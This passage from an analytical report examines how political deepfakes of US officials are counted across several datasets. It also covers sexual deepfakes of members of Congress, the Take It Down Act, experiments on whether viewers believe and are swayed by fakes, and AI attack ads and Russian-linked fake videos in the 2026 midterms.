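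Harris comes much closer to Trump in an academic count, *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (2026). Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues collected 414 samples of 2024 presidential election deepfakes from Purdue University's Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, fact-checkers and Google news alerts. They dropped samples that were no longer online, came from outside the main social media platforms or dated from outside May to December 2024. They counted a fake only once if it appeared on several platforms.

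Of the 231 that remained, 111 depicted or referred to Trump, 79 Harris, 38 Elon Musk and 20 Biden. Some fakes involve more than one of them, so the figures overlap. Trump's total was about 1.4 times Harris's, while in the Cybernews count it was almost 7 times Rubio's.

The dataset has its own weakness as a ranking, because it depends heavily on one week of the campaign. Six days between 14 and 20 August 2024 account for 149 of the 231 deepfakes, and 50 of those date from a single day. Postiglione and colleagues suspect that election events caused the burst, which came just before the Democratic convention. But they found their samples through news reports and fact-checks, so a few articles with long galleries of AI pictures could have produced a similar cluster.

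### Rates by office

According to Tampa Free Press, one in five Cabinet members and 1.6 percent of the 435 House members had at least one recorded deepfake. That makes three of 15 Cabinet members and seven representatives. Together with Trump and Vance, they account for 12 of the 23 officials, which leaves 11 senators and governors.

| Office | People searched | People with a deepfake | Rate | Instances |
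|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 1 | 1 | 100% | 90 |
| Vice President | 1 | 1 | 100% | 12 |
| Cabinet | 15 | 3 | 20% | 15–19 |
| Senators and governors | 150 | 11 | 7% | 16–20 |
| House | 435 | 7 | 1.6% | 19–23 |

The ranges in the last column come from the 17 unnamed officials, who have 21 instances among them. Each must have at least one, so only four are left to distribute. The table also assumes that the Cabinet has 15 members and that Cybernews put Vance in a separate category.

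The rate does fall as the groups get larger, as Compare the Cloud reports. But the average for the House is misleading, because seven members account for all of its instances. Ocasio-Cortez and Jeffries together have 14, five others have between five and nine in total, and the remaining 428 have none. A representative's chance of appearing in the count evidently depends much more on who they are than on being in the House.

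### Rates by party

Without Trump, Democrats have 37 of the 66 remaining instances, or 56 percent, which Tampa Free Press calls a "much more even" distribution. Excluding Rubio and Vance as well raises the Democratic share to 37 of 41 instances, or 90 percent.

The number of people points the same way. At most seven of the 23 officials with a recorded deepfake are Republicans, namely Trump, Rubio, Vance and up to four others. That limit relies on three assumptions:

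- each of the 23 has at least one instance;
- each instance counts for one party only, as the party totals suggest;
- Cybernews counted any independents with the Democrats.

The figures for office narrow this further. If Cybernews classed the two other Cabinet members as Republicans, they account for two of the four possible Republicans. That leaves at most two Republicans among the 18 governors and members of Congress with a recorded deepfake, so at least 16 are Democrats or independents. Republicans hold about half of the 585 posts in Congress and the governors' offices.

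Without Trump, the parties appear balanced because the count combines two very different groups. The Republicans are nearly all members of the administration, while the Democrats are in Congress or run states. One possible reason for this split is that Trump's account and Republican campaign accounts publish AI videos of their opponents, including Jeffries and Schumer. Reporters may also be more interested in such videos when the president posts them. But the number of instances is small, so a few heavily reported fakes of congressional Republicans would have changed this pattern.

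### The explanation from fame

The usual explanation for Trump's first place is that he is famous. It combines three claims:

1. A well-known face is more useful to a forger.
2. There is more footage of well-known people, so they are easier to fake.
3. Reporters are more likely to cover a fake of someone well known.

Any one of these would be enough to put famous people at the top of a list compiled from news reports. The first two concern how many fakes people make, but the third concerns only which fakes reach the list.

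The claim about footage is the weakest. According to Kapwing's *Deepfake Videos Have Gone Mainstream*, a realistic video needs 10 seconds of footage. Kapwing sells video tools and was promoting its own deepfake maker, so it had a reason to make the process sound easy. But even needing several minutes would be no obstacle, because every member of Congress makes speeches on camera. The maker of the Klobuchar video needed footage from only one hearing.

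The claim has more force for pictures generated from a written description. A model can draw a person from a name alone only if it has learned the face in training, and its training data will have included far more pictures of Trump than of a first-term representative. This may matter a lot, since 169 of the 231 fakes that Postiglione and colleagues collected were still images. But many tools let a user upload a photograph of the person, which removes the advantage.

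The 156 instances can't separate the first claim from the third, because each was counted only after somebody made a fake and a journalist wrote about it. In Ocasio-Cortez's first term, for example, only Nancy Pelosi got more media mentions among House members, according to Quorum, a company that sells software for tracking legislators. Ocasio-Cortez's nine instances could mean that forgers like to use her, that reporters like to write about her, or both.

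Counts of what people ask AI tools to make are more useful here because they don't depend on news coverage. Kapwing searched the requests on a popular AI video channel on Discord, a chat platform, for the names of 500 public figures. Trump's name appeared in 12,384 requests in 2024, ahead of Musk, Taylor Swift and Biden. PetaPixel's *Donald Trump Is the Most Popular Subject for AI Images* (2024) reports a similar count by the voucher site NetVoucherCodes for the image generator Midjourney. Trump's name appeared 241,975 times over two years, compared with 127,081 for the actress Ana de Armas and 98,953 for Biden.

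Press selection alone therefore can't explain why Trump comes first. People want AI media of him more than of other politicians. But a request isn't a published fake, and most people who type one are probably not trying to deceive anybody. PetaPixel's later article on Kapwing's figures, *Study Reveals The Most Deepfaked People of 2024* (2024), treats the 12,384 requests as finished videos. It compares them with Harris's 113 and concludes that a video of Trump is nearly 110 times more likely to be fake than one of her. That doesn't follow, because the likelihood also depends on how many genuine videos there are of each.

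These requests also aren't an exact measure of fame. Ana de Armas had more than twice as many Midjourney requests as Taylor Swift, who is surely better known. Murf AI, which sells AI voices, ranked people by web searches for an AI version of their voice, according to SecurityBrief UK. Trump came first with 46,770 a year. The physicist Stephen Hawking came second with 7,600, ahead of Barack Obama. Almost anyone would recognise Hawking's synthesised voice, and Trump's way of speaking is easy to parody. Some people may be more fun to imitate than others who are equally famous.

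The first claim also depends on reading "useful" broadly. Moore and others attribute the ranking to scammers' need for a recognisable face, but scams are a small part of what researchers find in collections of political deepfakes. Tuquero (2024) reported in *‘Not the AI election’* that satire was the most common purpose in the Purdue database, followed by damaging someone's reputation and then entertainment.

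The researchers behind that database later classified 70 deepfakes from the 2024 election by whether they were realistic and whether they flattered their subject. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found that 43.5 percent were unrealistic and positive, a type it calls "fanfakes". Only 11.6 percent, or about eight, were both realistic and negative. Several fanfakes used P'Nut, a pet squirrel that animal control officers had put down, to rally support for Trump. Such a picture adds as much to his total as a fabricated confession would, which suggests that enthusiastic supporters can also make a politician "most-deepfaked".

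Measuring the effect of press selection would require a search that doesn't start from news reports. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) took images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week around the vote and ran them through a detector. A similar scan for the 602 US officials could find fakes of obscure representatives that no journalist had noticed, but it would miss voice messages and anything sent privately. The results would also depend on the choice of platform. In the Canadian data, fakes on X were far more often defamatory than those on Bluesky.

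The party breakdown is the hardest part of the data to explain by fame. Congress has well-known Republicans, including the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader, yet the Cybernews data includes at most two Republicans from Congress and the governors' offices. If fame alone determined who was deepfaked, there should be more.

### What other organisations count

Purdue's database also favours fakes that have already attracted attention, because it starts from English-language posts and popular news sites and follows the links from one case to the next. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* explains that the database's first phase leaves out audio-only recordings, which would exclude the Rubio voicemails and the Biden robocall. The database does include "cheapfakes", which people make with ordinary editing. It also records the source, the sharer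 and the target separately, so a user could take out the pictures Trump posted himself, which Resemble's columns don't allow.

BrokerChooser, a company that helps people choose an online broker, ranks celebrities by their share of deepfake reports. In the 2026 ranking, according to Cheat Sheet, Trump accounts for 19.58 percent of reports, Musk for 10.49 percent and Brad Pitt for 3.26 percent. Those percentages are consistent with a total of 429 reports, 84 of them for Trump. The company presents the ranking as a guide to the faces scammers use, and its analyst advises readers to check that a regulator has authorised an investment firm. The advice is sound, but it also serves the company's interest in helping people choose brokers.

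These reports probably do not all concern scams. BrokerChooser's 2025 ranking, published by ITEdgeNews, had Trump first with 12.01 percent and the actor James Earl Jones tied for third. Jones was on the list because the game Fortnite used an AI reproduction of his Darth Vader voice, which he had permitted. Since an authorised voice reached third place in a fraud ranking, the reports that put Trump first may include plenty of jokes and propaganda.

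IdentifAI, an Italian company that sells deepfake detection, has by far the largest collection, with more than 10,000 incidents from January 2020 to March 2026. The collection includes incidents that received English-language media coverage or an explicit mention on social media, and a language model sorted them (Williams, 2026, *Deepfake report finds US & X lead global incidents*). Political manipulation made up 24.6 percent. News coverage of the collection does not rank individuals. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a weapon of mass manipulation* refers only to "prominent U.S. political figures" and senior Israeli politicians.

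The size of the collection is less impressive than it looks. IdentifAI found 3,165 incidents in March 2026 alone, according to Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*. That is nearly four times as many as Resemble found in the first half of 2026, so the two companies must define an incident differently. The language rule probably affects the results too. The United States accounts for 46.9 percent of IdentifAI's incidents but only 32 percent (787 of 2,430) of those in Surfshark's 2026 study, which draws partly on the OECD's multilingual collection.

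Two other companies sell protection against the misuse of people's likenesses. One of them, Loti AI, gets unauthorised content taken down. *Impersonator Accounts & the 2024 Election* (Elliott, 2024) reports that Loti AI counted 33,580 cases for Trump and 17,618 for Harris in the first three weeks of October 2024. Unauthorised content includes more than deepfakes. On YouTube, Harris had five times as much of it as Trump.

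McAfee, which sells a scam detector, publishes a list of the celebrities whose likenesses are most often misused. Taylor Swift leads the US list for 2025, with Scarlett Johansson second. Trump isn't in the top ten. McAfee can't have excluded politicians altogether, because Ocasio-Cortez is sixth.

| Count | What it covers | First | Second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews | Reported deepfakes of serving US officials | Trump, 90 | Rubio, 13 | 6.9 |
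| Surfshark, 2025 | Reported deepfakes of politicians | Trump, 25 | Biden, 20 | 1.3 |
| Postiglione and colleagues | Deepfakes from the 2024 election | Trump, 111 | Harris, 79 | 1.4 |
| BrokerChooser, 2026 | Reports involving celebrities | Trump, 19.58% | Musk, 10.49% | 1.9 |
| Kapwing | Requests to a video tool | Trump, 12,384 | Musk, nearly 10,000 | 1.2 |
| NetVoucherCodes | Requests to Midjourney | Trump, 241,975 | De Armas, 127,081 | 1.9 |
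| Murf AI | Searches for AI voices | Trump, 46,770 | Hawking, 7,600 | 6.2 |
| Loti AI | Unauthorised content, two candidates | Trump, 33,580 | Harris, 17,618 | 1.9 |
| McAfee, 2025 | Misused celebrity likenesses | Swift | Johansson | – |

Trump leads every count in the table except McAfee's. The counts aren't fully independent, since Surfshark and Cybernews both used Resemble's list, but the counts of video-tool requests and voice searches have little to do with that list. His first place is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of one database. In six of the seven other counts he leads, his total is less than twice that of the person in second place, the exception being Murf AI's ranking of voice searches. Cybernews gives him nearly seven times as many as Rubio, largely because it compared a president with people who are much less well known.

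## Sexual deepfakes that a count of news reports misses

A sexual deepfake is AI-made nude or sexual imagery of a real person, published without that person's consent. Researchers and lawmakers also call it nonconsensual intimate imagery. A count that starts from news reports will probably miss most of this material, because many of the fakes are on websites dedicated to them, where reporters seldom look, and the people shown have good reason not to draw attention to them. The first study to search such websites for members of Congress found sexual deepfakes of 26 members, nearly all women.

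### The search of eleven websites

The American Sunlight Project, a Washington think tank that researches disinformation, published the results on 11 December 2024 in *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*. It built a custom search engine to look through eleven well-known deepfake websites for members of the 118th Congress, which sat until January 2025. The researchers used first and last names, abbreviations and nicknames as search terms, according to The 19th, a news site about gender and politics that first reported the findings.

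They found 35,239 mentions of 25 women and one man, or nearly one in six of the women in Congress and one in 386 of the men. Younger members were more likely to be among the 26, but party and home state made no difference.

The project also reports that women were 70 times more likely than men to appear. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives about 62, so the 70 may be a ratio of odds or come from a statistical model. The project found only one man. Finding a second would have roughly halved both figures, but women would still have been more than 30 times as likely as men to appear.

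Before publishing, the researchers notified the office of every member they had found in the deepfakes. Material depicting 14 of them disappeared within 48 hours, according to The Hill's *Dozens of lawmakers victims of sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024). For another nine, the sites removed all or most of the material but left traces on landing or search pages. Some of the emptied pages still appeared in Google results.

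The researchers couldn't explain the removals and allowed that they "may be coincidental". Coincidence is hard to believe when the removals affected 23 of 26 members just after their offices heard about the images. But there may not have been 23 separate decisions, since one cautious site owner could have removed images of several members at once. The researchers also commented that women without the resources of a member of Congress would be very unlikely to get such a fast response.

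### What a mention is

A mention is a match for a member's name on one of the sites, not an image. If a video has the name in its title, its tags and a comment, a search could return three mentions of it. The American Sunlight Project's release doesn't distinguish mentions from images. It reports 35,239 mentions, but its headline refers to "tens of thousands of pieces" of deepfake sexual abuse and its opening paragraph to "over 35,000 instances".

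The average is about 1,355 mentions per member. Figures from another website suggest that the number of separate images was much lower. French investigators examining CFake, a site for sexual fakes of famous women, identified about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). That is about 22 items per person. At that rate, eleven sites would hold about 240 items per member. The comparison is crude because some people attract far more fakes than others and the sites may differ in size.

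The figure of 26 members is more useful than the 35,239, though it could be too high or too low. A nickname might match a performer or a private person, and a name might appear in a request for a fake that nobody made. But the search would miss any image posted without a name, and anything on other sites or in private chats. The figure also comes without dates, so some of the images may predate the member's time in Congress.

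### Why none of the 26 gained an instance

The American Sunlight Project's study came out well within the two years that Cybernews covered. Cybernews counted deepfakes of only 23 officials, according to Compare the Cloud, and at most 18 of them sat in Congress. So at least eight of the 26 members of Congress in the study had no deepfake in the Cybernews count, unless they had left office by 2026.

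The two groups also look very different. Four of the six officials with the most instances in the Cybernews count are men, and those four account for 120 of the six officials' 135 instances.

The April 2025 copy of Resemble AI's database does include the study, in two entries dated 6 and 7 January 2025. One lists the target as "Multiple female politicians across the US, UK, Italy, and Pakistan" and the other as "Female politicians worldwide". Their descriptions are so similar that they probably summarise the same news agency story. Both mention Angela Rayner, then Britain's deputy prime minister, the Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni and two Pakistani politicians. Neither mentions an American by name, because the American Sunlight Project had withheld the 26 names. A search for any member of Congress by name would therefore miss both entries, whichever column Cybernews used.

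Resemble isn't unusual in this. The AI Incident Database's *Congresswomen* page files the whole study as one incident, with congresswomen as the group harmed.

How much the study would have changed the Cybernews result depends on the unit:

| Way of adding the study | Instances added | New total | Trump's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incident with a group as its target | 0 | 156 | 58% |
| One instance per member | 26 | 182 | 49% |
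| One instance per mention | 35,239 | 35,395 | 0.3% |

The last row is not a meaningful measure, because nobody counted every web page that mentions a fake of Trump. The middle row is the fairest, though it is slightly too high if some of the 26 had left office or already had a sexual deepfake in the count. Trump would still come first by a wide margin among named officials, but the number of officials with a deepfake could roughly double.

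Resemble's list names some politicians targeted by sexual deepfakes, usually after the politician or somebody else has made the case public. Cara Hunter, a member of Northern Ireland's legislature, has two entries about a fake pornographic video that spread shortly before an election in 2022. Maryam Nawaz, chief minister of Punjab province in Pakistan, has one because people in Lahore filed criminal complaints over fakes of her. The closest American case is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who has spoken publicly about being the target of sexual deepfakes, as The Hill notes. Some of her nine instances in the Cybernews count may involve those deepfakes, but the coverage doesn't break the number down.

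A single entry can also cover a lot of material. An entry from January 2025 lists the investigative reporter Patrizia Schlosser as the target and describes MrDeepFakes, the site where she found fakes of herself. The site had tens of thousands of videos and images, and people had viewed its content almost two billion times.

### Legislators in eight democracies

Benjamin Shultz, lead researcher at the American Sunlight Project, has since extended the search to about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies and two dozen websites. *Who Gets Deepfaked*, which he wrote in 2026 for the European Digital Media Observatory, a network that studies disinformation, gives the preliminary results. Gender was by far the strongest predictor of whether a legislator's name appeared. Age and seniority predicted little, whereas in the study of Congress younger members were more exposed.

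Legislators were also less likely to appear if their country had an explicit law against such images. Shultz calls the effect mild and takes it as a sign that a ban can deter people. That may be right, but eight countries are very few for comparing laws. Legislators in countries with a ban might also be less well known abroad, or sites might remove their names for some other reason. Shultz planned to present the full results at the end of 2026.

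The new study supports the first study's finding on gender, but the same organisation produced it using much the same method. Shultz himself cautions that nobody can reasonably estimate the scale of the problem until platforms and web hosts cooperate.

He also repeats a widely cited estimate that 98 percent of deepfake videos online are pornographic. The share is much lower in Resemble's database. A report reproduced on the Dutch site ccinfo.nl, apparently one of Resemble's, puts nonconsensual explicit content at 32 percent of incidents, still the largest category. The first figure covers videos and the second covers incidents of every kind, so they aren't directly comparable. But one would expect such a gap if reporters write about frauds and political fakes individually and about pornography mostly in general terms.

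Journalists have found more cases by looking for them. *Fact check* (Wesolowski and Ali, 2026), an investigation for the German broadcaster DW, names Meloni, Kamala Harris, the Mexican president Claudia Sheinbaum, the European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the Pakistani minister Azma Bukhari among many women affected. Harris is the only American of the five, and she no longer held office when Cybernews did its count.

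The newest case that may involve a serving US politician is an advertisement for Kromix, an app that makes sexual fakes of real people from ordinary photographs. WIRED reported in August 2026 that Meta had run advertisements for the app. One showed a sexual deepfake of a woman who closely resembled a prominent female US politician, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple pulls AI ‘nudify’ app promoted in Meta ads*. Ahmed's weekly column for Resemble reports that there were 32 advertisements, aimed only at men, and that some ran for up to 46 hours. Apple removed the app within hours of WIRED's inquiry. Ahmed doesn't name the politician, so a search by name would not add the case to anyone's total.

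The Cybernews list covers no state politicians except governors. In September 2025, someone tried to blackmail an Indiana state representative with AI-made sexual images (OECD, *Indiana State Representative Targeted by AI-Generated Sextortion Deepfake*, 2025).

### The Take It Down Act

When the American Sunlight Project published its study, no federal law penalised people for making and distributing sexual deepfakes of adults. The Senate had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, and it became law in May 2025.

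The Act makes it a crime to publish such a forgery under four conditions, which the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* sets out:

- the forgery appears to show an identifiable adult in a sexually explicit way;
- that person did not consent;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- whoever posts it means to cause harm, or the post does cause harm.

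The maximum sentence for publishing a sexual deepfake is two years in prison, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). Someone who makes one and shows it to nobody doesn't meet this description of the crime.

The third condition could matter more for politicians than for other victims, because a defendant might argue that any picture of a senator is a matter of public concern. The argument looks weak for ordinary deepfake pornography, since the public learns nothing about the senator's work from an invented sex scene. It would be stronger for an obscene caricature with a political point.

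In a law review note, Greeno (2025) objects that the Act's wording is ambiguous and that its few exceptions are too limited. Greeno thinks this could discourage lawful speech and proposes changes to help the Act survive a constitutional challenge.

Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to give people a way to request the removal of an intimate image. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this duty, says platforms must remove the image and any identical copies they know of within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The duty covers most websites and apps that let users post their own content, and each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

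Shortly before the deadline, the FTC reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the rules. It also sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, objecting that they had no process for removal requests. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), with advice for people whose images were still up 48 hours after they asked for removal.

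The Act entitles everyone to removal roughly as fast as 14 members of Congress got in 2024, but a victim first has to know that the image exists. The members knew because researchers had told them. The duty to remove copies also covers only identical ones, so a cropped version may need a new request.

A removal process does little against a site that exists to publish these fakes. In the site's terms, CFake's operators told any upset celebrity to contact them, then asked why she felt disadvantaged when "practically every female celebrity in the world" was there too, according to TechSpot. In June 2026, US authorities seized the domain names of CFake and a related site, SOCFake, in their first such seizure under the Act. Italian police had alerted them to CFake, and French police arrested a man in Nice whom they accuse of being one of its administrators.

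The Justice Department lists legislators and government officials among the women on the sites, along with heads of state, royalty, athletes and journalists. It names none of them, so even a seizure involving hundreds of thousands of fakes would add nothing to any official's total in a search by name.

### Whether a count should name the victims

The American Sunlight Project withheld the 26 names so that people wouldn't go looking for the images. This concern is serious, since people on X posted the fake jeans video more after Amy Klobuchar wrote about it. That video was only vulgar, whereas every new viewer of a sexual deepfake adds to the harm. A public ranking of the women in Congress with the most fakes would also help people find the images.

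A ranking in the news would reach millions of people who had never thought of searching for a particular congresswoman. The sites already list their victims by name, and CFake alone had four million views a month, but those views came from people who had already found the site.

There is a good case for leaving out the names, but the women don't have to be counted as zero. The American Sunlight Project published totals for women and men without identifying anyone. Resemble could record how many serving officials each entry covers, and Cybernews could have added a line for unnamed members of Congress under its ranking.

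Outsiders can't check anonymous figures without repeating the search, so they couldn't tell if two of the 26 were really other people with the same names. Another research group could check the list in confidence. The published categories would also have to stay fairly broad, because a figure for women in the Cabinet, for instance, might narrow the possibilities to a handful of people.

Some victims choose to go public. Ahmed reports that Meloni posted an AI image of herself in lingerie on her Facebook account on 5 May 2026 to denounce it. Ocasio-Cortez drew on her own experience when she introduced a House bill that would let victims sue. A database can name both women without revealing anything they wanted to keep private. But if it names only those who come forward, a politician's total will depend partly on her willingness to talk about the fakes.

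## What the fakes do to viewers and elections

Coverage of the Cybernews count warned about the midterm elections of November 2026. The reasoning behind such a warning has four steps:

1. People often make deepfakes of politicians.
2. Viewers believe the fakes.
3. Believing them changes what viewers think of a politician, or how they vote.
4. The fakes reach enough voters to affect a result.

The count is evidence only of how often people fake politicians. It is a poor guide to how often they faked midterm candidates, because 115 of the 156 instances involve Trump, Rubio and Vance, none of whom was on the ballot.

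### AI in the campaign

The count also left out many people on the ballot. James Talarico, a Democrat who won the Senate race in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms, according to Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). He was a state representative at the time, so he wasn't among the 602 officials Cybernews searched for.

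The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, finds AI advertisements by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for AI images in the advertisements it already monitors. It had found 33 by May and at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By 11 October the totals were 220 advertisements and $137 million (Solender, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, 2026). The project says its count is an undercount.

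*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the total after the vote and attributes 90 percent of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. The total is more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, which implies spending of no more than about $62,000 in a presidential election year. That seems too low to be a full count.

Not all of these advertisements are deepfakes. In one from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, an AI-generated Tooth Fairy can't afford to pay children. Much of the AI material that campaigns produce is more ordinary. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) used AI detectors to study websites, X posts and emails from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. It found that AI content increased, that campaigns often didn't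 disclose it, and that challengers used more of it than incumbents. The paper also cites an estimate that AI generated about 12 percent of the images in ordinary users' X posts about the 2024 presidential election.

So AI media of politicians was common in 2026, though a list of serving officials was the wrong place to look for it.

### Whether viewers believe the fakes

Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) cites political strategists, experts and one 2025 study as evidence that AI advertisements work. That study, Momeni's *Artificial Intelligence and Political Deepfakes* (2025), analyses the comments under an Instagram deepfake of Hillary Clinton and concludes that people struggle to identify deepfakes and that the fakes affect their opinions. But people who comment on a video aren't typical of those who see it, and their comments can't show what they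 thought of Clinton beforehand. Only an experiment could show whether a video changed anyone's mind.

For *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (2026), Amacher, Banner and colleagues ran an experiment at Utah Valley University with 632 Americans. They asked each participant about a fictional ballot measure on housing assistance, then showed a video for or against it. Some participants saw a real video and others saw an AI version of it. The researchers revealed only afterwards that the video might be fake.

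Of the participants who watched an AI video, 16.4 percent correctly called it a deepfake and 58.7 percent thought it was real. Participants who said they were extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than those who had never heard of them. Age made no meaningful difference either, although Gerbo (2026), in a video report for The Washington Times, cites University of Florida researchers who think older voters are easier to fool.

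Across both kinds of video, 19.3 percent of participants answered "deepfake". If about half of them saw each kind, roughly 22 percent of those who watched a real video must have called it fake, a slightly higher share than for the AI videos. People therefore couldn't tell real videos from AI ones, and weren't simply too trusting.

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger found that people considered deepfakes of politicians about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. A summary of the study, *Deepfakes Fool Voters*, puts the sample at 5,750 Americans. AI video has improved since those experiments, so any advantage it has over text may have grown.

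### Whether a fake changes opinions

Amacher and colleagues asked participants about the ballot measure before and after the video. Opinions moved by about the same amount whether the video was real or AI-made, KSL reported in *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026).

The experiment supports a weaker claim. The researchers measured the size of each change but ignored its direction, so a viewer who turned against the video's argument counted the same as one it persuaded. They also describe no group that answered twice without watching a video, and some people change their answers anyway. The AI videos presented an argument about housing policy and didn't show a real politician saying something disgraceful, which is what most people fear from a deepfake.

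*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) comes closer to supporting that fear. In a study of 443 participants, the researchers compared deepfakes they had made about invented political scandals with the same kind of misinformation in text and synthetic audio. The deepfakes planted false memories of the scandals and, in some cases, reduced people's stated intention to vote for the politician. The largest reduction, 20 percent, is substantial, but other results were smaller, and the deepfakes weren't consistently more effective than plain text.

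A larger experiment raises doubts about whether viewers' belief in a deepfake matters at all. In 2021, Michael Hameleers and three colleagues recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and surveyed them three times within a week. Some watched a genuine political speech, while others watched a deepfake, which in the American version showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters. The study appeared as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), and Petrova (2026) describes it in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

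Most viewers found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches, yet their opinion of the politician still fell. It fell most among the politician's supporters, since those who already disliked Pelosi had little room to think worse of her. Fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the video but didn't repair the politician's reputation, and a warning beforehand did almost nothing. The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week. Petrova gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how far opinion of a politician would fall on the first day.

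| Study | Participants | Did viewers believe the fakes? | Did opinions change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barari and colleagues | 5,750 | About as much as false text or audio | – |
| *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* | 443 | Some formed false memories | Voting intention down by up to 20% in some cases |
| Petrova on Hameleers | Over 3,000 | Much less than real speeches | Yes, but it mostly faded within a week |
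| Amacher and colleagues | 632 | 58.7% thought the AI video was real | About as much as with real videos |

If the damage from one viewing lasts only days, a fake shown in March would have little effect in November unless a campaign kept showing it. Campaigns do repeat their advertisements, and in Hameleers's experiment a second viewing hurt Pelosi further.

Outside the laboratory, people also see news, other advertisements and their friends' opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is the closest thing to a realistic test, though it used conversations instead of deepfakes. Researchers enrolled 4,423 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota on an online platform, where AI covertly tried to persuade them over eight weeks, with little effect. The volunteers were more politically engaged than other voters, so they may have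 been harder to persuade, and a shocking video might work differently from a conversation. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a few AI videos can change many votes.

### Talarico reads his own posts

On 11 March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a digital advertisement of nearly a minute and a half, according to Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). In it, an AI-generated James Talarico smiles in front of a Texas flag and reads social media posts the real Talarico wrote years earlier. One is "Radicalised white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country." A voice whispers "white men", and the fake Talarico responds, "So true. So true." Small letters in the lower right corner read "AI-generated".

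The committee's spokeswoman told Reuters that Democrats were panicking at Talarico's "own words". That fairly defends the quotations but not the faked performance. Talarico wrote the posts, but he did not read them aloud with evident pleasure in 2026, as the deepfake shows him doing. An expert quoted by the television station KEYT made the same point, saying that seeing a candidate read real posts "lands differently" and can reasonably count as deceptive. The committee had already used this technique on Chuck Schumer.

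Later advertisements showed him saying things he had never said. The campaign of his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, showed him defacing a Bible with crayon and announcing that God was "non-binary". A Trump-aligned group showed him in a dress, singing about transgender children, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*.

These videos could harm a candidate even if nobody believes them. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told PolitiFact (2026) that candidates would have to spend time answering false stories instead of getting their own message out.

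### Massie and two Democrats

A political committee called MAGA Kentucky sponsored the advertisement against Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who had fallen out with Trump. It ran before his primary in May. AI images show him dining with the Democrats Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, holding hands with them and checking into a hotel. The narrator accuses him of being in a "throuple", a three-person romantic relationship, and calls it "worse than adultery" because he had betrayed Trump. A small disclaimer mentions AI.

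The advertisement works whether viewers take the affair literally or as a metaphor for voting with Democrats. Massie said its makers hoped older people wouldn't realise it was "an AI-generated lie". His supporters also used AI in advertisements, including one that shows his challenger, Ed Gallrein, abandoning Trump in a foxhole.

Massie lost by 10 points. Gerbo says the advertisement partly "did its job", but Seth McLaughlin, the reporter Gerbo interviewed, thought it "quite debatable" whether the advertisement could be connected to the loss. McLaughlin's caution is justified, because this race drew more advertising money than any earlier House race and Trump's supporters had plenty of other reasons to vote against Massie.

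The advertisement would count as three instances if counted by person depicted, one each for Massie, Ocasio-Cortez and Omar. It attacked only Massie, and included the two Democrats because Republican primary voters dislike them.

### Celebrities against the Democrats

On 11 and 12 September, at least eight posts on X carried AI videos of celebrities calling Democrats "pedophiles" and telling Americans not to vote for them. Researchers who track pro-Russian accounts gave 16 such videos, all with CNN's logo, to the Russian news outlet The Insider, which published *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). The researchers attributed the videos to Matryoshka, a network of automated accounts linked to Russia. The celebrities included Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher.

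In October, two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees said that a classified US report also blamed Russia for an online campaign against candidates, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Their account included no proven attempt to hack voting systems or campaigns.

The audience for the celebrity videos was probably tiny. Posts from the network could show 200,000 views within an hour and then stop gaining any, and they drew almost no likes or reposts. Bloomberg concluded, according to Meduza, that fake engagement had inflated the views.

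Another Russian operation, known as Storm-1516, may have been more successful. On 20 October it began spreading videos on X that falsely accused Talarico of sexual assault, and one post had more than 1.3 million views. The view count doesn't show how many viewers were real people, or how many of those were Texans. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes videos against two Democratic Senate candidates that misused the names and photographs of real people. Such videos can harm the private people they show as well as the candidates they accuse.

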